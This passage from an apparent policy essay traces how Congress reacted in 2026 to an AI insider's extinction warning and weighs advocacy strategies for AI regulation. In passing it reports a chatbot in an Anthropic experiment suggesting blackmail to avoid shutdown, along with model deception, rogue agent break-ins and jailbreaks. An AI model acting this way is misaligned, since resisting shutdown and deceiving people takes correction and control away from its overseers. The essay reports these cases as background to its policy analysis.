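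| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | 3 September 2026 | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| Senate safety bill | Klobuchar (Democrat), Cruz and Thune (Republicans) | 10 September 2026 | Set "commonsense guardrails" |

Congress had passed none of these by early December. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the Frontier Act's introduction. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, contrasted the voluntary Stop Rogue AI Act with the ban that Sanders and Casar announced the same day. Only the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune first became public after Coxon's post.

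### Congress reacts

Most members who called for action that week were Democrats, but some Republicans did too. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who had once warned that regulation would put America behind China, went on the television programme *The View* and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

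The best evidence that Coxon himself changed something is that people with knowledge of the Senate talks told Semafor his resignation was a large part of the motive for the talks. These sources thought the bill was the only realistic chance of a safety law before the election and might appear the following week. Senate negotiators offered a draft in September that would have let the government block unsafe models, but it hadn't become law by December.

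Elsewhere the warnings mostly "breathed new life" into older proposals (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Representative Ted Lieu promoted the kill switch bill, while his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, was more guarded and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Hawley and Blumenthal pressed party leaders for a vote on their year-old bill. Hawley also told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and sent the company 16 questions. Sanders arranged a closed briefing with Hinton and others for senators from both parties.

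The proposal with the most support was a select committee, a special panel on a single subject. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders to create a bipartisan one with subpoena power. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request at the end of September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In the House, Lieu and Representative Bill Foster wanted one if Democrats won the majority.

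A select committee is easy to support because members can back it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or what to do about it. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The same Democrat supported the committee, partly because its members could learn about AI. The main resistance came from members of existing committees who didn't want to lose authority over AI.

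### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar published their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to send the department their plans before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one. The government would also have to seek an international ban. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, whereas the British bill allows a life sentence. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

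The bill resembles Gladstone AI's 2024 plan, but it defines the banned systems by their abilities instead of by computing power. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions. One covers systems that match or exceed human mental performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The other covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

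The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the ban could cover models that companies already sell, since researchers had been finding deception in models for years. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, so the sponsors presumably meant something narrower, but a court would have to go by the wording.

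The two sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gave several reasons. Sanders compared the possible damage to that of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and also worried about democracy and the financial system. In the announcement he objected to leaving "the future of humanity" to a few "Big Tech oligarchs". Casar talked about Americans' security, freedom and lives, and complained that government regulated the most advanced AI less than the average food truck. Neither argued from job losses in that announcement, although arguments about jobs had done best in the American message test.

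Even some allies had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had already called for an enforceable deal with China before Coxon's warning, so he wasn't objecting to strong measures in general.

### The president and the Speaker

With only four working days left before a six-week election recess, House Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a bill on data centres but planned nothing broader on AI, and said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". On 16 September, Trahan and Beyer publicly asked House leaders to act at once (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026), but the House left without passing a safety law. The Senate's Republican leader, John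 Thune, was reportedly negotiating one.

Other critics doubted the motive. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026), published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, puts Coxon's time at Anthropic at six weeks rather than four months. Axios found that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The post would be odd marketing, because it told future investors that the company had no plan for controlling its main product. A related charge is that such warnings help large companies by bringing in rules that only they can afford to follow, which could be true even if the warnings were sincere.

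The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about human extinction and that his priority was staying ahead of China (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). Three days later he blamed "very negative forces" for the concerns (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). He also called them part of a "sick conspiracy" (Reuters, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, 2026).

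On 14 September, Trump posted on his own network that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was a "HOAX", and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded regulation that could bankrupt them, and said that China would do nothing to hinder AI. According to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), he thought the only guardrails the country needed were a smart president and the United States itself.

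So Trump answered an argument about catastrophe with one about security, as JD Vance had when an interviewer asked him about a pause. Some House members disputed that conclusion on security grounds. On 24 September, while Trump was meeting President Xi Jinping, the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) asked him to work with China on testing and incident reporting. In a press release, the caucus argued that America could set rules while protecting its security and its lead in AI.

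That week Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". This is probably why federal agencies began using the term for existing systems that autumn. The new usage is awkward for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence, because the president now uses the word for something he wants America to have first.

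Still, his administration responded to the incidents. In October, the month after he called AI takeover a hoax, NIST and two security agencies issued their voluntary practices on control incidents.

### After the midterms

In November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two contenders for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a plan on AI from their first day. In the letter he backed a select committee and independent evaluations of models (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, to keep the systems from "advancing beyond our ability to control them". Senate Democrats were by then debating how to pass AI rules quickly, according to *Senator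 proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026).

On the same day, Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on AI safety. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, notes that seven of the 26 founding members were Republicans. Including the three co-chairs, the total is eight out of 29. As a voluntary group, the caucus can organise briefings and endorse bills but can't send one to the floor. Its members disagree about how far to go. Whitesides rejected the choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether", while Casar, a founding member, had co-written the ban on superintelligence.

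Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan went further than most. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reported on 7 December that she wanted an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres. She also wanted to halt chip sales to China, presumably so that it couldn't use the pause to catch up.

Slotkin (2026) also proposed a joint committee of the House and Senate with "full power to pass laws", modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear energy from the 1940s. Only the full chambers can pass a law, so she probably meant that the committee could send them bills directly, whereas Gallego's select committee would only recommend legislation. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, had argued for a joint committee because of the danger that AI would automate AI research.

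The new majority will still have trouble passing a pause. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, doubted that a bill would get that far. He argued that technology companies fund politicians and write their own rules, and that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it".

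California enacted two AI safety laws around this time. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. But Governor Newsom had signed both by the end of the week Coxon resigned, so Coxon is very unlikely to have caused them.

### Which reasons legislators gave

Very few of these politicians relied on extinction alone. The table compares four documents by what their authors put first.

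| Document | Opens with | Then adds | Asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's announcement, 3 September | Machines that people cannot control | AI agents hacking companies, biological weapons | A ban and a pause |
| Gallego's press release, September | Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings | Jobs, national security, elections, children | A Senate select committee |
| House caucus launch, 19 November | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control, national security | The summer's incidents, American innovation | "Targeted" safety laws |
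| Hickenlooper's letter, 19 November | Jobs, energy bills, water | A catastrophic incident, war, terrorism, loss of control | A select committee, perhaps a ban on self-improving AI |

Senator Ruben Gallego cited extinction to explain why the subject was urgent, but he based most of his argument on other concerns. In a passage his office quoted in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, he wrote that Congress did not need to "resolve every disagreement among experts about timelines or probabilities". This let senators support the proposed committee whether or not they believed Coxon.

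The caucus launch is the clearest case of advocates openly giving catastrophic and security reasons together. In *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Representative George Whitesides's office, the founders name "catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems, and threats to national security" in a single sentence, but they don't mention extinction. They also released a one-page summary that describes hackers using AI against infrastructure and banks, so a member could join for that reason alone.

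In a two-page letter, Hickenlooper put accepted concerns first and still suggested one of the strongest measures of the autumn. Critics of this approach expect it to produce weak proposals that miss the real danger. His letter is a counterexample, though he only suggested the measure. It helped that he raised loss of control in the same letter instead of leaving it for a later meeting.

### Why did Congress react this time?

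Frank language alone can't explain the response in Congress. The heads of leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, yet three years later few members of Congress had publicly discussed the danger. Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members called for action.

His sacrifice may have made him more believable, because it is harder to accuse someone of promoting a company after he gives up shares in it. But he had been at Anthropic for months at most, so he may not have given up much. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) points out that Hinton and the former OpenAI researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had raised the alarm before him. This warning stood out because current employees confirmed it under their own names. According to Axios, the story became far more explosive when Hubinger did so. Hubinger had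 kept his job and presumably his shares.

The summer's incidents had a clearer effect on what legislators said than the warnings did. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI could do. Sanders had cited such incidents twice before Coxon resigned. When the House caucus launched in November, its founders cited the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins as justification, and only Beyer mentioned warnings from researchers. This matches the results of the Engagious focus groups, where the Hugging Face attack worked better than executives' warnings.

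Advocates had also been making their case to Congress for years. ControlAI had been briefing congressional offices, and other groups had been lobbying for longer. This work could explain why so many members had a bill or a position ready when reporters called, but not why they all spoke up in the same week.

Democrats also had an electoral motive. In polling that Smalley cites, more than half of voters considered AI a major issue, and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. Many were already angry about jobs, power bills and data centres. Democrats could therefore attack Republicans for inaction without deciding how likely extinction was. Representative Joe Morelle said that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing for four years.

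The timing suggests that both the warning and the incidents mattered. The Hugging Face attack was public by early August and had prompted letters and bills, but no rush of members demanding action. The 2023 statement came before any such incidents and had even less effect on Congress. Coxon's post probably prompted members to demand action, while the incidents gave them a reason they could defend to people who didn't believe him. With only one such episode, nobody can tell whether a similar post about cyberattacks, from an equally well-placed insider, would have had as much effect.

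## What does each strategy put at risk, and when is one the better choice?

A campaign for AI regulation can fail to get a law passed. It can also do damage, for instance by producing a weak law that gets in the way of a better one, or by making governments more eager to build the technology it warns about. Advocates who lead with accepted concerns run different risks from those who talk openly about extinction, and some of these risks are much easier to reduce than others.

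### Laws that miss the danger

Legislators who pass a law to solve one problem have little reason to make it solve another. California's chatbot law, for example, does almost nothing about loss of control. The forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that such laws can leave people who fear extinction worse off than having no law.

The writer imagines that officials come to see two dangers in AI: people can "jailbreak" models, or trick them into ignoring their safety rules, and people can use them to make pathogens. Legislators regulate both. In this scenario, OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks, Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data, and both companies keep building more capable systems. Everyone obeys the law, but one of those systems still starts pursuing goals of its own.

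Advocates who wanted to repair this law would first have to regain the attention of officials who had moved on, convince them of a second, stranger danger, and explain why they hadn't mentioned it before. Then they would need the agreement of everyone with a say over amendments, including people who had accepted a delay in AI's economic benefits only until companies fixed the jailbreaks. Advocates would now be telling those people to wait longer, for an unrelated reason.

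A commenter replied that even flawed rules get people used to treating AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight, which could matter a lot if the danger grows slowly. The post's writer has since added that it no longer fully represents their views.

Events so far only partly support the pessimistic argument. Britain's Online Safety Act did expand, though not towards covering loss of control, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pursued both child safety and advanced AI in the same autumn. A narrow law would do the most obvious harm if it overrode a stronger one. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 feared this outcome.

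### Security arguments and the race with China

Advocates who warn a government that AI could give its enemies a terrible weapon also tell that government that AI could give it the same kind of weapon. The same forum post expects intelligence officials to hear points about AI's capabilities "ten times louder" than points about its dangers. It says governments see AI as a gun that also produces money, and that they understand why they should keep it away from thieves but don't realize the gun might act by itself unless someone explains this to them.

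Ted Cruz and JD Vance both cited the race with China as a reason not to slow down. In remarks quoted by MIRI, Cruz wanted to do "everything possible to unleash competition with China", and Vance feared that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. These remarks suggest how a security argument could persuade a government to race, although neither man was responding to one. The Harris brothers are a closer example because they first asked for a treaty and later advised the United States to stay ahead.

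Open warnings of catastrophe can also contribute to a race. In *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, a forum discussion, the founder of PauseAI argued that campaigners now reveal little, because governments already know from ChatGPT and the companies' own promises that AI is powerful. Another participant answered that earlier advocacy had "directly contributed" to the founding and first funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, people who feared superintelligence helped start the race among companies without using any security argument.

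A third participant suggested being more specific about the kind of power AI offers. States want nuclear weapons because they can deter enemies, but a sensible state has no use for an engineered pandemic virus, which would kill indiscriminately and deter nobody. Officials who see superintelligence as more like the virus have less reason to want to get it first.

This is a good argument, but an advocate can't make it without explaining loss of control, because a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owner would be the most useful weapon ever built. An advocate therefore needs to give both reasons, not just the security rationale, to have an answer for an official who wants to win the race.

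### What exposure has cost

According to the forum post, a plan that leaves out the main reason is a bad one if it would stop working once the officials involved read a newspaper article about the people behind it. Two groups of advocates have since faced articles of roughly that kind.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has long worried about AI's threat to human survival and gets most of its funding from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow.

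The coverage mainly damaged trust in them. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said the arrangement suggested an attempt to mask who was behind the fellows. A watchdog group called it a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Senators' offices had to insist that they made their own decisions. The reporters also obtained an email in which Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, circulated a plan for licensing AI developers and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet".

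Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that many groups it funded didn't share its fears. RAND said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it wasn't final. But Politico also found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued a diversity of views.

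Some people in this network were open about the catastrophic rationale. Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The reporters mostly revealed money and connections. Advocates who speak frankly about extinction can still look secretive if they are vague about who funds them.

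Humans First had the opposite problem, because its public message did not closely reflect its origins. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), it grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 Humans First brought left-wing and right-wing activists together in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran and Trump ally.

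On 18 May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release, a far stronger request than a chatbot law. But on the same day the group had to answer questions about its origins. Some of Trump's allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy backers presented as a popular movement. The publisher Jordan Schachtel accused the group of putting a new "wrapper" on a regulatory programme to sell it to conservatives.

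Kremer answered that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined, that it had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that he hadn't given to the center for several years. She said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping people to kill themselves. She may well be sincere, but the accusation still hurts because her audience is the one most likely to distrust the original backers. The harm is hard to measure, since nobody knows how many more people would have signed without the accusation.

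### Warnings with dates on them

Stating catastrophic reasons openly avoids most of that trouble but carries its own risk. Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If that hasn't happened by 2030, opponents will quote the phrase, and few will mention that it said "could" or that Coxon was reporting what AI developers believe.

A warning that gives a modest probability of catastrophe should lose little credibility after a safe decade. Suppose a listener gives equal probability to the view that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction within ten years, which is Evan Hubinger's minimum estimate, and the view that it has no chance. After ten years without a disaster, the listener should still give the first view a probability of about 47%, because survival was 90% likely under that view. If the warning had been of a 90% chance, that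 probability would fall to about 9%.

Listeners don't do this sum, though, and they remember the headline better than the percentage. The people spreading the message also have reasons to make it more dramatic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a YouTube video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until its maker, Drew Spartz, replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then got 10 million views. The new title was based on a real detail in the research paper, but viewers who later look up the experiment may feel misled.

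Advocates can reduce this risk by tying a warning to what AI systems can do instead of to a year. For example, a warning that nobody should build a system able to improve itself before anyone can control it would still apply after 2030. Leaving out the date makes the warning somewhat less urgent, which is probably why people keep giving dates.

### Whose interests does a warning serve?

When people who work for AI companies say their product might kill everyone, some listeners assume they are trying to promote it. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative site, called Coxon's resignation "an op". The writer pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares and that OpenAI had just released a stronger model. People at three AI safety nonprofits had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, and the writer traced their groups' funding to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

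Coxon denied on Fox News that he had coordinated with anyone. A shared donor is weak evidence that he did, because people who work on AI risk would have spread the year's biggest news about it anyway. The same article said that the concerns "still should be taken seriously", whatever the motive. So the accusation doesn't always make people dismiss the danger, though it gives them a reason to distrust whoever proposes the remedy.

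The charge that regulation protects big companies is older and more substantial. In 2023 the researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, which would entrench them. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on rich companies but not on smaller ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing at the time because it "looks like picking winners".

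Raji and Levine could each be right about a different law. A rule that applies only above a high threshold spares most small companies, as Levine said. But a start-up competing at the frontier would have to cross that threshold, and a slow or expensive licence might stop it, as Raji feared. The charge that regulation protects leading companies is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, since those companies would lose the most. Advocates can therefore partly answer the charge through their choice of policy.

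Advocates can also keep their distance from AI companies. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump call AI safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates weren't raising the alarm to help AI labs. But he admitted "a real risk" that many advocates were too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

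### Will one party own the issue?

The Daily Wire cited a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who answered Coxon's post by calling for regulation, all but three of them Democrats. The writer presumed that Democrats wanted to derail the AI companies they couldn't control. If many Republicans come to see the warning as a Democratic cause, it will lose their party's support, and a federal law needs votes from both parties.

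Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit on AI and civil rights, thinks this has begun to happen. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer in the spring that money going to the rival camps had polarised the field, and that policymakers now saw AI safety as something to embrace or, in the administration's case, to resist.

Voters were less divided. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll from an organisation that wants regulation, calls partisan differences "negligible" and finds more concern than excitement in every group of voters. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. Both surveys came before President Trump called AI takeover a hoax. Voters often follow their party leaders, so the agreement may not last.

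Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in America and that his movement had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs" (*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). The Engagious focus groups suggest proposing specific measures, such as a kill switch, as a precaution. Conservatives there were more receptive to these than to "more regulation", which they distrusted as an idea. Kremer found that left and right couldn't work together even on concerns they shared, so leading with accepted concerns doesn't remove the risk of polarisation.

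### Can a weak reason spoil a strong one?

Adding a second reason may make a case little or no more persuasive, although open dual-rationale advocacy is based on the assumption that two reasons are better than one. A researcher describes for the Rotman School of Management how they and two colleagues proposed that extra arguments have conflicting effects, which can cancel out. In a survey of 249 people that the researcher also describes, 59% thought that giving many arguments would persuade better than giving few.

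Presenting a weak argument alongside a strong one could be more convincing than the strong one alone if listeners add up the strength of the arguments, or less convincing if they average it, as one bad exam lowers a student's average mark. Obermaier and Koch, in *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), ran four experiments to find out which happens.

In one experiment, a fictional politician wanted to renovate a cultural centre. The strong argument was that new heating and insulation would cut pollution, and the three weak ones were about a window, some lighting and broken tiles. Support averaged 3.88 out of 5 among people who read only the strong argument and 4.22 among those who read all four, so people had added up the arguments. In another experiment, about a railway line, the strong argument was that passengers would save half an hour. Adding three weak ones, such as a quieter ride,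 lowered support from 3.75 to 3.47.

Obermaier and Koch think the difference came from how weak the weak arguments were. Participants rated them 0.78 points below the strong one in the first case and 1.31 points below it in the second. A later experiment on health checks supported this explanation, since moderately good extra arguments helped and poor ones hurt. Whether an advocate should add a second reason therefore depends on how much weaker the audience finds it than the first.

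Extinction is usually the weaker reason with the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that it persuaded people less than any other theme they tested, including weapons. But it isn't weak for the same reason as a broken tile, which hardly anyone cares about. People would care very much about extinction if they believed it might happen. Nobody has shown that a doubtful argument about something enormous dilutes a case the way a believable argument about something trivial does.

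The nearest test is *When Less is More*, a preprint that includes experiments on arguments for AI regulation, and its results were mixed. Adding a weak argument reduced persuasion in the first study, but the second did not replicate this. In the third, a weak argument reduced persuasion when it contradicted what people already believed. If that result holds up, the risk is greatest with sceptics, and an advocate meeting one might reasonably wait until later in the meeting to raise extinction.

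The security reason can also be the weak one. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* describes its author's complaint about a campaign page, which claimed that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. A security specialist would have asked why criminals would want to shut down the internet, and whether defenders might use the same AI to fix the flaws first. The campaigners changed the page after the complaint. People who fear extinction may know far less about cyberattacks or labour markets than about AI, and officials can easily find an expert who will notice their mistakes.

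Opponents of regulation have the same difficulty. Engagious also tested a script of optimistic claims about AI, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy.

### A rough calculation

A simple model helps to show what the choice depends on:

**value = chance of passage × share of the danger addressed × chance the law lasts**

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose a bill argued for on accepted grounds has a 40% chance of passing and would deal with 20% of the danger, while a bill argued for openly has a 15% chance and would deal with 60%. If both laws are equally likely to last, the expected share of the danger dealt with is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 for the first bill and 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 for the second. The open campaign is slightly better, and stays better as long as its bill's chance of passing is above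 0.08 ÷ 0.60, or about 13%.

Small changes reverse the result, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Accepted frame | Open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Both laws are certain to last | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 |
| The weaker law has a 90% chance of lasting, the stronger 60% | 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.072 | 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.054 |
| Both campaigns ask for the weaker law, and frankness costs five points | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07 |
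| Exposure has a 25% chance of sinking the accepted-frame bill | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 |

How long a rule lasts probably depends more on what kind of rule it is than on the reason given for it. Transformer credits advocates who worked quietly inside government with helping to bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump then cancelled it, which a president can do in a day, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote. A law can also lose its supporters. Parents will defend a child safety law for years, but no comparable group yet supports a law against loss of control of AI.

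The gap between 40% and 15% is also questionable. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, the six messages that shifted several attitudes did so by only one to four percentage points, and none of the messages tested increased donations. If AI is similar, changing the wording alone is unlikely to more than double a bill's chances. Most of the gap would have to come from what the bill requires, which fits Governor Newsom's habit of signing mild bills and vetoing strict ones regardless of the reasons supporters gave.

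The risk of each strategy depends heavily on whether the two campaigns want the same law. If both want incident reporting, either choice of reason may carry little risk, since SB 53 passed with loss of control in its text. A campaign to ban superintelligence has to be open about its reason.

The model omits the risk of racing, which could make a campaign's value negative. If a security argument has a 5% chance of setting off a government race that makes the danger 40% worse, that subtracts 0.02, a quarter of the accepted-frame bill's value. Open warnings may also carry some of this risk.

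The calculation also leaves out later campaigns. If a second attempt at the strong law follows, having passed the weak law might raise its chances by, say, five points, because officials would already have a regulator and some experience. That would add 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.012 to the accepted-frame campaign, enough to put it ahead. But a failed open campaign might also help the next one by making the subject familiar. The open campaign fails 85% of the time, so the same five-point gain would add 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.60, or about 0.026. Both figures are larger than the original difference between the strategies, and either could be negative if the first campaign leaves legislators feeling deceived or tired of the subject.

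How much of the danger a law addresses depends partly on how quickly the danger arrives. In the comments on *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, one reader gave an 80% chance to a world in which AI improves slowly enough for people to react. The reader assumed that gradual regulation would work half the time in that world and never in a fast one, so its overall chance of success is 40% (80% × 50%). The reader gave a bolder strategy a 5% chance in either world. With the other numbers unchanged, the bolder strategy is more likely to work only if the chance of the slow world is below 10%.

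The writer objected that we live in one particular world and should try to survive in it even if it is the hard one. But as the reader said, we don't know which world it is. The 50% figure is the weak point in the calculation, because a gradual strategy works only if somebody strengthens the early rules in time. People who expect superintelligence within a few years have good reason to put that figure much lower.

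### Can different groups carry different messages?

Each advocate has to choose what to say in a given meeting, but different groups in a movement can make different arguments at the same time. One group could campaign for a ban because of extinction risk while another works on child safety. Researchers who study protest call the more extreme group a "radical flank" and have long asked whether such groups and moderate ones help each other. A radical flank might make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or it might discredit the whole movement.

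*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this on 2,772 people in two experiments, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants read about one group and then about a moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers varied whether the first group had a radical agenda, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, and whether it used radical tactics, such as damaging property. The table gives average support for the moderate group in the climate experiment. Higher numbers mean more support.

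| First group's tactics | First group's agenda moderate | First group's agenda radical |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Radical | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about four points on average. A radical agenda made no significant difference to that support in either experiment, but it greatly reduced support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group fell from 4.46 to 2.53.

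*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports less consistent results from two experiments with violent and peaceful protesters. Among 485 people in Britain, the peaceful protesters gained support when they appeared beside a violent group. Among 455 Americans, they gained no significant support, but the violent group lost support by comparison. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes two studies that found disruptive protest hurt people's opinion of the activists but found no sign that it reduced support for the wider movement.

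The radical flank effect looks small outside the laboratory. Researchers writing in Big Issue report that people who knew about a protest by Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and disrupted sports events, became more likely to support the moderate Friends of the Earth. But *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that surveys around real events support the effect only "to a very small extent".

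Berglund and colleagues also found that Just Stop Oil got far more press than Greenpeace but did not control what the press said. Newspapers filed most of the stories under civil unrest and crime, and filed almost as many under tennis as under climate change. The protests did not turn the public against climate policy, and they made politicians talk about new oil and gas licences.

These findings apply only loosely to AI. Most groups that want to ban superintelligence have radical agendas and peaceful tactics. For example, ControlAI briefs legislators, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. That puts them in the top right of the table, where the moderate group's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This evidence suggests that a campaign for a ban won't harm a group that only wants incident reports, but won't help it much either. It might still help in a legislature, where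 a moderate bill can look like a compromise, but the experiments didn't test that.

Participants in those experiments also saw two separate groups, one right after the other, which makes a contrast easier to notice. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade people that the two groups are one. Opponents of AI regulation are already trying this. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others in the industry blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" in general. The researcher Anton Leicht had warned in 2025 that a popular movement would expose "reasonable AI safety organisations" to association with people who seem like cranks.

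Shared funding makes that association easy to draw, as happened with Humans First. A division of labour therefore works best between groups whose concerns really differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI whose supporters included labour unions and a conservative think tank, and notes that such allies don't necessarily share the fear of extinction. A reporter who investigated a union's interest in AI would find that it worries about its members' jobs, a concern it already states publicly.
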